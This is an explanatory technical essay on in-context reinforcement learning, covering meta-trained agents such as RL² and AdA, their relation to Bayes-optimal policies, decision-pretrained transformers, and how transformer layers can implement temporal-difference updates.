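Algorithm distillation trains a network to imitate other agents as they learn. In an older method, the network itself acts in thousands of tasks, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights so that it earns more reward. Both the outer loop, which adjusts the weights, and the inner loop, in which the network adapts to a task with its weights fixed, are then reinforcement learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* calls it surprising that this training produces an inner loop at all, since the network has no learning algorithm to copy. It is less surprising because adapting to each task can earn the network more reward.

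### Rewarding a whole series of attempts

Two groups published the method in November 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. In Duan and colleagues' version, a recurrent network gets several episodes on a randomly drawn task. At every step it receives its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode, along with the usual observation. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next, and the experimenters clear it only when they draw a new task. The outer loop adjusts the weights to maximize the discounted reward from the whole series:

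$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{nT-1} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the task, $n$ is the number of episodes, $T$ is the length of each episode, and $t$ counts steps without resetting between episodes. The tasks require different behaviour and the network isn't told which one it has, so it can maximize its reward only by inferring the task from its own actions and rewards.

This objective also rewards exploration. An agent trained on single episodes gains nothing from information that would only help it in later ones, but here the later episodes count too. Wang and colleagues showed the effect with a bandit that has eleven arms and allows five pulls per game. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1, and the good arm changes from game to game. The eleventh arm never gives more than 1, but the exact amount reveals which arm is the good one.

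One of the first ten arms is the good one, and pulling the eleventh reveals which. For a single pull, choosing among the first ten is better, with an expected payoff of 1.4 against 0.55 for the eleventh. Over five pulls, an agent that searches the first ten arms one at a time and stays on the good one if it finds it collects 11 on average, while an agent that pulls the eleventh arm first and then only the good one collects 20.55. The trained network learned the second strategy, although its training included no separate reward for gathering information about the task. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method that uses posterior sampling, searched through the possible good arms instead.

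When Wang and colleagues stopped giving the network past rewards as input, it performed at chance on every bandit problem they tried, so the weights alone were not enough.

### How the learned algorithms compare with designed ones

Duan and colleagues compared their network with human-designed bandit algorithms. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the network earned an average total reward of 83.5. An approximation of the Gittins index, a method for optimally balancing exploration and exploitation, earned 82.8, and random choice earned 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9, less than the Gittins approximation's 463.7.

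To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins choices, and it matched the Gittins score. So the network's memory was good enough for the harder bandit, but the outer loop had not found the right weights. Imitation can evidently produce a better inner loop than reinforcement learning does, if a good teacher exists.

The pattern was similar in small random worlds with ten states and five actions. Over ten episodes the network beat every designed algorithm, scoring 156.2 against the best one's 150.2. Over 100 episodes the best designed algorithm was ahead, 1,973.9 to 1,913.7. Duan and colleagues suggest that when there is too little time to learn a world properly, it is better to stop exploring early, and that the network learns to do so by training on short series of episodes.

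A learned algorithm also absorbs assumptions from its training tasks, which speed up adaptation but can mislead it when a new task violates them. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on two-armed bandits where the arms' reward probabilities always added up to one, so a failure on one arm was evidence in favour of the other. These networks did better on such bandits than networks trained on independent arms, but worse when the arms were independent. For example, if an agent trained on the linked arms starts on one that gives a reward 60% of the time, it will infer that the other does so 40% of the time and stay where it is, even if the other arm's true probability is 90%.

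### Success on the first attempt and improvement afterwards

An agent that does well in a task it has never seen may be learning the task or using a skill it already had. Telling these apart requires comparing its first attempt with later ones. Duan and colleagues' maze experiment shows how much this comparison matters. They trained an agent to use images to find a randomly placed target in small mazes, with two episodes in each maze. They then tested it for up to five episodes in each new maze, some of which were larger.

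| Episode | Success, small mazes | Average path, small mazes | Success, large mazes | Average path, large mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 52.4 steps | 97.1% | 180.1 steps |
| 2 | 99.6% | 39.1 steps | 96.7% | 151.8 steps |
| 3 | 99.7% | 42.6 steps | 95.8% | 169.3 steps |
| 5 | 99.6% | 43.9 steps | 96.1% | 169.3 steps |

Path lengths fell between the first episode and the second, by 25% in the small mazes and 16% in the large ones, which is evidence that the agent learned in context. Its success rate is almost no evidence of this, because it was nearly perfect from the start and a good general strategy for searching mazes would be enough to produce it. Path lengths rose somewhat after the second episode, perhaps because training had never gone past two episodes. Duan and colleagues also saw the agent occasionally forget where the target was and search for it again.

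Wang and colleagues' version of a classic experiment on monkeys separates the two more cleanly. The agent sees two unfamiliar images and has to choose one by turning its view towards it. One image gives a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 1, and this stays the same for ten trials, although the images swap sides at random. Nothing in the agent's training could tell it which new image is the good one, so its first choice is a guess. From the second trial on, a fully trained agent always chose correctly, even if its first guess had been wrong. The test images had never appeared in training. (Not every training run got this far: with the better of two network designs, 43% of runs reached the maximum score.)

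If an agent does better on its second trial at a task than on its first, a fixed skill can't explain the improvement, because the weights and the task are the same and only the agent's memory has changed. But success on the first trial doesn't show that the agent merely applied a fixed skill, because a long trial leaves time to try something, fail and try something else.

### AdA and its world of hidden rules

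The tasks so far are narrow, and most require the agent to discover only one thing. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the same method to a far more varied set. Its agent, AdA, moves through simulated 3D worlds with ramps, plateaus and loose objects, which it sees from a first-person view. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and the agent collects reward while the goal is met.

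A system of production rules makes the tasks hard. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. Often the goal object doesn't exist at first, and the agent has to create it through a chain of rules. Other rules are dead ends that destroy something the agent needs. The rules may be visible, partly hidden or completely hidden. If they are completely hidden, the agent can discover them only by moving things around and watching what happens.

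A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the world resets while the agent keeps its memory. In training, AdA got one to six trials per task. The team estimates that the system allows at least $10^{40}$ tasks, and generated a pool of 25 billion for training.

The tasks are less varied than that number suggests. They are built from twelve kinds of object (four shapes in three colours) and a handful of relations between them, such as touching, being near and holding. A new task is a new combination of these. The agent has to find out which combination it faces, but it has already trained on rules of the same sort.

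### What it took to train the agent

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its internal activity from earlier steps and attends to it later. The standard version stores 300 steps, the length of the longest trial. Because each of its six layers can pass on information from further back, the memory could in principle reach back 1,800 steps. An ordinary recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt in this world, although such networks had been good enough for bandits and mazes. Adding attention over the recurrent network's past activity closed most of the performance gap with the Transformer-XL.

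Random tasks from the pool are mostly too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from, so the training system selects tasks automatically. In the version used for the main results, the system keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks and favours those where the agent's value estimates are badly off (a large temporal-difference error). It measures this error only in the last trial on a task, when a large error means the agent still has more to learn. Large errors in earlier trials may just mean that the agent is exploring. Agents trained with this curriculum did much better than agents trained on tasks drawn at random.

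The third ingredient is distillation from a teacher, which is different from algorithm distillation. The team first trained a smaller agent from scratch to serve as the teacher. For the first four billion steps of its own training, AdA chose its own actions but was also trained to match the teacher's action probabilities at each step. The largest network did worse without the teacher than a network less than a tenth of its size (counting only the transformer's weights), but clearly better than that network with the teacher. As in Duan and colleagues' largest bandit problem, the outer loop was the bottleneck.

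The learning algorithm also trains AdA to predict rewards, values and its own actions four steps ahead. Four steps last about half a second, so these predictions don't look far enough ahead to lay out a route through a 40-second task. Such agents might still plan in some less obvious way, and Wang and colleagues had already found behaviour that suggests this.

### Does AdA improve with practice?

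The Adaptive Agents Team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, giving it 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials and scoring only the last. With more trials, the score rose on over 80% of the tasks. The largest gain came between one trial and two, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice the maximum in training.

AdA receives the number of remaining trials as an input, so it could have scored higher in the last trial just because this input marked it as the last. To test this, the team compared AdA's first-trial scores in runs of one trial, where the first trial is also the last, with those in runs of eight. The scores were almost identical, so the gains in later trials must come from AdA's experience in earlier ones.

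The same comparison shows that AdA doesn't give up reward in the first trial to learn more for later ones, whereas Wang and colleagues' agent did so with the eleventh arm. The AdA team suggests that this may be the best policy in these tasks, or that training discouraged such sacrifices by discounting later rewards. The first explanation seems somewhat plausible, because an agent that doesn't yet know how to get any reward loses none by exploring.

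How long AdA keeps improving also depends on how many trials it was trained on. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after 13 trials. When the team trained on up to 24 trials and extended the memory to match, improvement continued over runs of more than 30 minutes. The team concludes that AdA combines knowledge from many trials rather than just following a simple strategy based on the previous one. The critic's rule was for the Dark Room, where one rewarded episode contains everything the agent needs to know. When a task has several hidden rules, however, a single trial may reveal only some of them, and an agent that remembered only its last reward would have no record of the attempts that failed.

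### The comparison with people

To compare agents with people, the team wrote 30 tasks by hand and recruited 100 players. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the rules of the world. They then attempted each of the 30 tasks once, in a run of one, two, three, five or eight trials.

Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials. On most of the tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' scores, especially over the first few trials. Comparing absolute scores is less reliable because players reported lag that may have held them back. The team therefore also plotted each side's scores relative to its own best, to make their rates of improvement easier to compare.

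"Human timescale" describes only the inner loop, in which AdA adapts to a new task. Training AdA took 100 billion steps, equivalent to more than a century of continuous play, and training the teacher took another 25 billion. The human players had a lifetime of experience handling objects, but they learned this particular world from 23 practice tasks. AdA adapts quickly largely because of the computation done beforehand, as with any amortized policy.

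### Two difficulties AdA got round

In the task "Wrong Pair Disappears", AdA has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. Two hidden rules determine that bringing one pair of objects together creates the cube, while bringing another pair together destroys things the agent needs. The agent can go down some drops but not back up, and much of the world is out of view.

With only one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and either found the solution or reached a dead end. With more trials, it found the right pair, then collected the objects by shorter routes and combined them sooner. When given eight trials, it scored close to a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks by the last trial. So the agent can recover from a wrong move, but it does so in the next trial.

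The team calls AdA's early behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration", based on watching the agent. An agent that tries one pair after another can look systematic without being so. Counting how often AdA repeats a pair that has already failed would provide stronger evidence.

The other case involves a habit that AdA seems to have acquired in training. A yellow cube is visible at the start but disappears from view before the path forks, and the agent has to remember to go right. On its own, AdA tended to go left, towards a black cube and a dead end. The team then let a human expert control the agent's body for the first trial, while AdA received the usual observations. In the second trial AdA went right, even though its training had never included demonstrations of this kind. One successful example in its memory was enough to override the habit, although AdA learned here from the expert's success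 rather than from its own mistakes.

The same method works with two players. In "Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly", an opaque wall separates two copies of an agent trained partly on cooperative tasks, and two of the three initial objects can't be moved. To create the goal object, the players have to pass three objects over the wall in a particular order. Their score rose with the number of trials. The wall is there from the start of every trial, so the result shows that the pair learned to work around a lasting obstacle but doesn't test whether they could deal with one that suddenly appeared.

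### Where it failed

People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. In "Spacer Tool", the player must bring two objects close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them together with a third object. The team attributes AdA's failure to its training tasks, in which using one object to move another is extremely rare.

AdA couldn't use the solution even when a human expert demonstrated it in the first trial, so the failure wasn't simply due to a lack of successes in its memory. The version with further weight training on the test tasks also failed. The same happened in "Transform to Transport", where the agent has to turn a fragile object into something it can carry and then turn it back. These tasks most resemble what people mean by finding a way round an obstacle, because they need a means that the agent has rarely or never used before. AdA's adaptation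 apparently consists of choosing among and refining things it already knows how to do.

After watching a demonstration of a solution that used one or two rules, AdA often reproduced it at once. When the solution needed three or more, AdA tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. AdA also solved some tasks that people couldn't, such as a version of "Small Workstation" in which the player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking them off. All the rules of that task were visible, so people probably struggled with the fine control.

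### Larger models, more tasks and later systems

The team found that agents adapted better after training on a wider range of tasks, as expected if adaptation depends on what training has made familiar. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks outperformed agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network benefited more. Larger networks and longer memories also raised scores, especially when the agent had many trials, so they improved adaptation more than first-attempt skill. But larger networks helped only if the worlds were varied enough. When the team replaced the worlds with a single empty room and kept the number of tasks the same, networks above a moderate size got worse.

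Later work has pursued both training routes, reinforcement learning and imitation. *AMAGO* (2023) kept reinforcement learning as the outer loop but combined a transformer with an algorithm that learns action values from stored experience. It performs competitively on difficult robot benchmarks, according to *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Run and Ding place ReLIC in the same family of agents with long contexts. XLand-100B, a large dataset of recorded learning histories, and Vintix, an agent trained across several domains, belong to the imitation route.

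The two routes can also be combined. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Tarasov and colleagues (2025), who started from algorithm distillation but trained the transformer to maximize reward, and reported about a 30% improvement over the original method. This fits the earlier experiments. An imitator can learn an inner loop that would be hard to discover through reinforcement learning, and training on reward can make the network outperform the agents it imitates.

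## Is an adapting agent just a fixed policy over histories?

Whether an agent is trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, its weights are frozen after training. The network is then a fixed function from the history so far to probabilities for the next action. A sceptic can therefore say that the agent learns nothing at test time and only follows a history-conditioned policy learned during training. On this view, when the agent changes its behaviour after a failure, it is only giving the response that the policy already assigns to a history containing that failure.

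The view that an adapting agent is just a fixed policy over histories is the strongest deflationary account of in-context reinforcement learning, because any problem of learning an unknown task can be rewritten as a larger problem with a fixed solution.

### The unknown task as part of the state

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action settle the probabilities of what happens next, so a policy only has to look at the state. An unknown task breaks this. On the walled grid, moving east from the second column may or may not work, depending on a layout that the agent can't see. But suppose the agent knows which tasks are possible and how common each one is. It can then keep a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each possible task $M$. After an action $a$ takes it from state $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

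$$b'(M) \propto b(M)\,P(r, s' \mid s, a, M)$$

The state and the belief together do settle the probabilities of what happens next, including what the next belief will be. So the pair can serve as the state of a larger problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The most reward an agent can expect with $n$ steps left is

$$V_n(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{r,\,s'} P(r, s' \mid s, a, b)\,\big[\,r + V_{n-1}(s', b')\,\big]$$

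where $V_0$ is zero and $P(r,s' \mid s,a,b)$ averages over the tasks in proportion to the belief. Exploration needs no special term here. An action that earns nothing but sharpens the belief can lead to a pair with a higher value, and the equation already counts that.

A policy that achieves this maximum is called Bayes-optimal. Since the history determines the belief, such a policy is a fixed function from histories to actions.

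### An arm worth trying

As an example, a bandit game has two arms and lasts ten pulls. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Arm A is good in 40% of games, where it gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and bad in the rest, where that probability is 0.1. It doesn't switch between good and bad during a game. On the first pull, A's chance of giving a reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, so it looks worse than B. Pulling B every time gives an average total reward of 5.0.

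Now suppose the agent tries A once. If A pays, the probability that it is the good version rises from 0.4 to 0.36/0.42, or 0.86, and its chance of paying again rises to 0.786. If A fails, the probability of the good version drops to 0.07 and the chance of a payment to 0.16. An agent that stays with A after a success and moves to B after a failure earns on average

$$0.42 + 9\,(0.42 \times 0.786 + 0.58 \times 0.5) \approx 6.0$$

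The trial loses 0.08 on the first pull and gains more than 1 over the other nine. Working backwards from the last pull with the equation for $V_n$ gives a slightly better policy, which keeps pulling A until A's failures outnumber its successes and then pulls B for the rest of the game. This policy earns about 6.14, the most any policy can.

This agent tries an arm that looks worse, tolerates a setback after early successes, and gives up on an arm when the evidence turns against it. A stored table could produce all of this behavior, even though an observer might well describe it as running an experiment. Each pull adds one of four possible entries to the record (two arms, two outcomes), so there are 349,525 different records of nine pulls or fewer, and a table can list the best arm for each. An agent that follows the table will encounter at most 1,023 of them.

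Filling in the table requires considering what each pull might reveal and how to respond. The agent using the table looks up one row per pull, without any search. This is amortized optimization applied to the whole learning problem. So giving up reward now for information later, as Wang and colleagues' agent did with the eleventh arm, isn't evidence of planning at decision time.

### Why training across tasks favours this policy

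According to a theory that Ortega and colleagues published in 2019, meta-training approximates such a table without anyone having to fill it in. The theory starts with the outer loop, which raises the network's average reward over randomly drawn tasks. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes the same average, with each task weighted by how common it is, so meta-training estimates the Bayesian objective from samples. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020).

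The network doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule, because randomly drawn training games already occur in the proportions the rule gives. In 1,000 training games with the two arms, A is good in about 400 and bad in about 600. If the network pulls A first every time, A pays in about 360 of the good games and 60 of the bad ones. So A is good in 86% of the 420 games whose record starts with a success on A, which matches Bayes' rule. Training favours whatever earns most across those 420 games, so the network learns to respond to this record as a Bayesian would. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls this amortized Bayesian inference.

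The theory also explains why Wang and colleagues' networks did badly on independent arms after training on linked ones. A Bayesian whose prior came from the linked arms would also do badly.

But the theory assumes that the network can represent the best policy and that the outer loop finds it, which it failed to do on Duan and colleagues' 50-armed bandit. The training procedure matters too. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) point out that a Bayes-optimal agent maximises average reward alone, so it is indifferent between a certain payoff of zero and a gamble that averages zero. They changed the training environment to make it appear to anticipate the agent's choices, for example by making its plans more likely to succeed, and the agents became sensitive to risk. With other changes, agents learned to treat unfamiliar situations differently from familiar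 gambles. These agents are still fixed functions of their histories, so a sceptic can accept the finding, but it shows that memory and meta-training don't guarantee Bayes-optimal behaviour.

### Comparing trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. In ten of them, a recurrent network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as the flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode had 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks per task.

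The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents, making nearly the same predictions and earning nearly the same reward on the bandits. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but reached nearly the same solution. In the examples shown, the match held for 30 steps, although training had covered only 20.

For the bandits, the Bayes-optimal agent used Gittins indices calculated in advance, because evaluating the full recursion before each pull would take too long. So even the benchmark agent didn't search while it played.

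The second comparison concerned internal structure. According to the theory, a trained network's memory should track the task's sufficient statistics, the few numbers that contain everything relevant from the past. For a coin, these are the counts of heads and tails. To test whether one agent could simulate the other, Mikulik and colleagues treated each as a machine that moves from one memory state to the next. They trained a separate small network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's, then checked whether the translated state led to the same output.

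Translation from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked well, but translation in the other direction was often much less accurate. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks remember more than they need. A Bayesian who has seen heads, tails, heads is in the same state as one who has seen tails, heads, heads, because the counts are equal. A network may store the two sequences differently, and nothing in training penalizes this.

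The successful direction, translating network states into Bayesian beliefs, is weaker evidence than it first appears. A table that stored complete histories could also be translated this way, since every history determines a belief, and its outputs would match the Bayesian agent's if its entries were correct. On the bandits, even untrained networks often had states that translated about as well as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of large random networks to give each history a distinct state. Training clearly changed the outputs, so the evidence that distinguishes trained networks is again their behaviour. The paper's title says that trained agents "implement" Bayes-optimal ones, which is true of their policy, but it is less certain whether they reach that policy by updating something like a belief.

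### Learning to predict the best action

The two-arm policy came from maximizing reward over a series of pulls. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that a network can learn to explore without that objective. Their decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) trains on examples that each consist of a record of interactions with some task, a state from the same task, and the best action in that state. The actions in the record may be random. The experimenters find the best action using their knowledge of the task, or by training an ordinary agent on it. The network then learns to predict it from the record:

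$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(a^{*} \mid s, D_j)$$

Here $D_j$ is the first $j$ steps of the record and $a^{*}$ is the best action. Unlike algorithm distillation, DPT doesn't need records that show improvement.

If the network fits this data perfectly, its action probabilities are

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s, D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\pi^{*}_M(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi^{*}_M$ is the best policy for task $M$. This is Ma and colleagues' formula with the best policy for each task in place of the source algorithm, so drawing an action from it amounts to posterior sampling. In the two-arm game, A is the best arm in 40% of games, so a perfect DPT would pull it first 40% of the time. As in noise distillation, the exploration comes from uncertainty, and it fades as the record settles the matter.

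This policy is not Bayes-optimal. In the two-arm game, posterior sampling earns about 5.8 on average, less than an agent would earn by trying A once and then following the evidence. It would also never pull the eleventh arm in Wang and colleagues' task, because that arm is informative but never has the highest reward. A history-conditioned policy therefore doesn't have to be optimal, and which one a network learns depends on its training objective.

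In practice, DPT matched Thompson sampling and UCB over 500 pulls on bandits with five arms and noisy payoffs. In another test, the payoffs of different arms depended on a few shared features, and the records came from a version of Thompson sampling that didn't use them. DPT still learned to use the shared structure and nearly matched an algorithm that was given the features. In a 10×10 Dark Room with unseen goals, it earned 61.5 on average from records of random behaviour that had earned 1.1. When a record included a step that reached the goal, DPT went straight there, as the critic's rule for algorithm distillation would also predict.

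### What the equivalence assumes

Lee and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, DPT and posterior sampling produce the same distribution of behaviour. The most demanding assumption is that the network exactly reproduces the probabilities in its training distribution for every possible record. They justify this by letting the amount of training data go to infinity. Another assumption is that the actions in the records depend only on what had happened so far. An expert demonstrator who already knows the best arm violates this, because the demonstrator's choices reveal something about the task.

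For tasks with several steps, the proof also applies to a modified DPT whose input includes the actions it has taken so far in the current episode. A posterior sampler picks one hypothesis and follows it for the whole episode. The original DPT samples an action afresh at each step, so if the goal could be to the east or the west, it could start one way and then turn back. Lee and colleagues call the original a convenient approximation.

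*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) covers DPT as a special case of a more general theory. Later papers have sometimes repeated the conclusion without all of its conditions. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (February 2026) called the posterior sampling interpretation "rigorously proved" and described a trained network as implicitly forming a belief over tasks, sampling one and following its best policy. The theorem shows that an ideal network would act as if it did these things, but not that any actual network takes these steps or that one trained on a finite dataset acts this way.

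### Testing for posterior sampling

Chen, Du and colleagues tested the second of these in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (October 2026). They use a broad definition, under which a network is a posterior sampler if some prior over tasks, combined with some fixed way of acting in each task, would produce its action probabilities. The network doesn't need to represent a belief internally. They derive two conditions that any such network must meet, given some assumptions about how it treats rewards.

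Sufficient-statistic invariance requires the network to respond identically to records that contain the same relevant evidence. For ordinary bandits, this evidence is the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm, so the order of the pulls shouldn't matter. Chen and colleagues tested for this invariance both by sorting each record from lowest to highest reward and by replacing each arm's individual rewards with new ones that had the same average.

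Under the martingale property, a network's current belief must equal the average of its possible beliefs after the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. In the two-arm game, the belief that A is good starts at 0.40. After one pull of A, it will be 0.86 with probability 0.42 or 0.07 with probability 0.58, which averages to 0.40. Testing this property requires a network to generate possible continuations of a record, including rewards, but DPT predicts only actions. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, and GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records produced by Thompson sampling.

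All three networks failed the invariance tests on every kind of bandit and at every record length, with 5,000 games per test. DPT′ failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two. But on bandits with normally distributed payoffs, GDPT's losses closely followed those of Thompson sampling, so a network can match the performance of a posterior sampler without being one.

Many of the p-values are below $10^{-100}$, but p-values are a poor measure of how large the violations are. If rearranging the records shifted an action's probability by one percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of five points, 5,000 games would give a p-value of about $10^{-45}$. The altered records are also unusual. A long record sorted from worst to best would almost never occur in training, and the noise in the replaced payoffs has a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.3 for real ones.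 The tests show that the networks don't follow Bayes' rule on every record, but the networks may come much closer to it on ordinary ones.

DPT′ may also fail the martingale test because it learns to predict the reward of the best arm. If its continuations use those rewards, they will be too favourable, and even a perfect DPT′ would fail in the two-arm game. It would choose A 40% of the time and then generate a reward as if A were certainly good. After one simulated pull, its average belief that A is the better arm would rise from 0.40 to 0.55. GDPT's failures are more informative because it predicts the rewards of whichever arms Thompson sampling pulled, which avoids this problem. Some of its failures are slight, however. On bandits with binary rewards, starting from 50 pulls that GDPT had made itself, its p-values ranged from 0.013 to 0.099.

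Chen and colleagues also redesigned DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the record couldn't affect them. The networks automatically passed the sorting test but still failed the others, so sensitivity to order is only part of the difference. That sensitivity is consistent with Mikulik and colleagues' suspicion that recurrent networks store sequences that a Bayesian would treat as equivalent.

### One function, many programs

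The deflationary account is compatible with a network that departs from Bayes' rule, because such a network is still a fixed function from histories to actions. The account's weakness is instead that different computations can implement the same function.

Very different programs can play the two-arm game perfectly. The table stores an answer for each record. A counter could track A's successes minus its failures and switch to B once the difference fell below zero. A planner could work through the equation for $V_n$ before every pull, comparing all the ways the rest of the game might go. All three would make the same choices in this game, although only the planner searches explicitly.

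A literal table is impossible for larger problems. With ten arms, 100 pulls and payoffs of 0 or 1, there are $20^{99}$ possible records before the last pull, or about $6 \times 10^{128}$. A network that plays this game well, as Duan and colleagues' did, can't have stored a separate answer for each record. It must compute its responses from something more compact, which could be counts, an approximate belief, value estimates that it updates as it plays, or the results of a search.

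The description "fixed policy over histories" also fits too many systems to support the sceptic's conclusion that nothing is learned. The planner on the walled grid runs an unchanging program that chooses each move based on the history of its moves and bumps. Q-learning uses a fixed update rule, and apart from random choices, its table of values depends only on its starting values and its experience. If being a fixed function of experience ruled out learning, Q-learning wouldn't learn either. The sceptic is right that an agent can explore well without any search at decision time, so flexible behaviour could have a source other than fixed skills and planning. But identifying the program a trained network runs requires evidence from inside the network, or histories on which the candidate programs would choose differently.

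## Can a forward pass perform reinforcement learning updates?

An in-context learner may be running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in its forward pass. Each layer of a transformer adds to the output of the previous one, so if one layer can perform one step of a learning algorithm on the data in the context, a stack of layers can perform several steps in a single forward pass. Researchers have found weights that make a transformer do this with temporal-difference learning, and in some very small settings training has produced nearly the same weights.

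### How attention can compute the update

Temporal-difference learning usually corrects one value after each step. A batch version goes through all the recorded transitions together. It computes an error for each one from the current values, then corrects every state's value at once:

$$\delta_j = r_j + \gamma V(s'_j) - V(s_j), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \sum_{j:\,s_j = s} \delta_j$$

Transition $j$ goes from state $s_j$ to $s'_j$ with reward $r_j$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. One such pass is a sweep.

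In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) found weights that make one attention layer perform exactly one sweep. Each transition becomes an input column containing the state, the next state multiplied by the discount factor, and a slot that initially holds the reward. A final column, the query, contains the state whose value the network should estimate and an empty slot.

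Attention works by scoring how well columns match. For simplicity, suppose that two states either match exactly or not at all, and that the step size is 1. Then each layer changes the slot $y_j$ of a transition as follows:

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j + \gamma \sum_{i:\,s_i = s'_j} y_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,s_i = s_j} y_i$$

The first sum, over transitions that start where transition $j$ ended, is the amount by which the sweep raises the value of the next state. The second, over transitions that start where $j$ started, is the rise in that state's own value. So the slot starts as the reward and afterwards always holds the transition's current temporal-difference error. The query's slot accumulates the errors of transitions that start in the query state (with the sign reversed), which makes it the value estimate, so the network doesn't need a separate table of values.

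### One step of credit per layer

The last three moves of the walk across the open grid go from the second column (A) to the third (B), then to the fourth (C), and then to the goal. The context contains each move once, only the last move earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Layers completed | Error, A to B | Error, B to C | Error, C to goal | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
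|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first layer can give a value only to C, because only the move from C earned a reward. Once C has a value, the move from B to C looks better than expected, so the second layer gives B a value too. Giving A a value takes a third layer, so a two-layer network would leave A at 0 no matter how many successful walks its context contained. An ordinary temporal-difference learner doesn't have this problem because it keeps its values and can correct them later, whereas this network starts from zero in every forward pass.

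One way round the limit is to change the attention mask, the fixed pattern that controls which columns contribute to which. Wang, Blaser and colleagues show that a different mask lets an error reach earlier transitions within the same layer, shrinking by a constant factor per step. With a factor of 0.9, a single layer would give all three values in the example. This method corresponds to TD(λ), a known extension of the algorithm, though they leave open whether training would produce it. Another way is to run the same layer repeatedly. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that one linear layer can perform one sweep, add the result to its input, and perform the next sweep from there, so generated steps replace additional layers.

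### What training produced with linear attention

The weights discussed so far come from a proof. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also show a 15-layer network whose value estimates improve, on average over 300 random tasks, as its context grows, but they set that network's weights by hand too. They use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that turns matching scores into positive attention weights that add up to one. They also restrict the task to policy evaluation, in which a fixed policy generates the experience and the network estimates values but doesn't choose actions.

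The finding about training comes from a smaller network with three layers that shared the same weights. It trained on 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem, with each state described by four numbers. The outer loop also used temporal-difference learning, and its only objective was accurate value estimates. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the hand-built ones, apart from their overall scale.

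This is better evidence than a match in behaviour, because in a network this small one can read the computation from the weights. The researchers didn't see the update emerge when the transitions or the descriptions of the states were the same in every task. A network that is always given the same descriptions can presumably use a more specialized method.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues prove less about training than they observe. Their theorem shows that training, on average, never leaves a certain set of weights once it has entered, and that this set includes weights that implement the update. It doesn't show that training reaches this set, and it covers only one layer, which corresponds to the first sweep. All values are zero in that sweep, so each error equals the reward and the value of the next state has no effect. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the use of next-state values, which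 distinguishes temporal-difference learning from adding up rewards.

*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2025, extends the theory to deep networks. It assumes an idealized input that lists every state once, with its reward and the exact probabilities of what follows. The error remaining after $L$ layers is then at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest value, so with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, 30 layers leave an error of at most about 4% of that value. The paper also proves that the average update training would make to the hand-built weights shrinks to zero as depth grows. These weights are therefore a global minimum of a training loss defined as the size of that update. Other weights may also be minima, and the proof doesn't establish which one training will reach.

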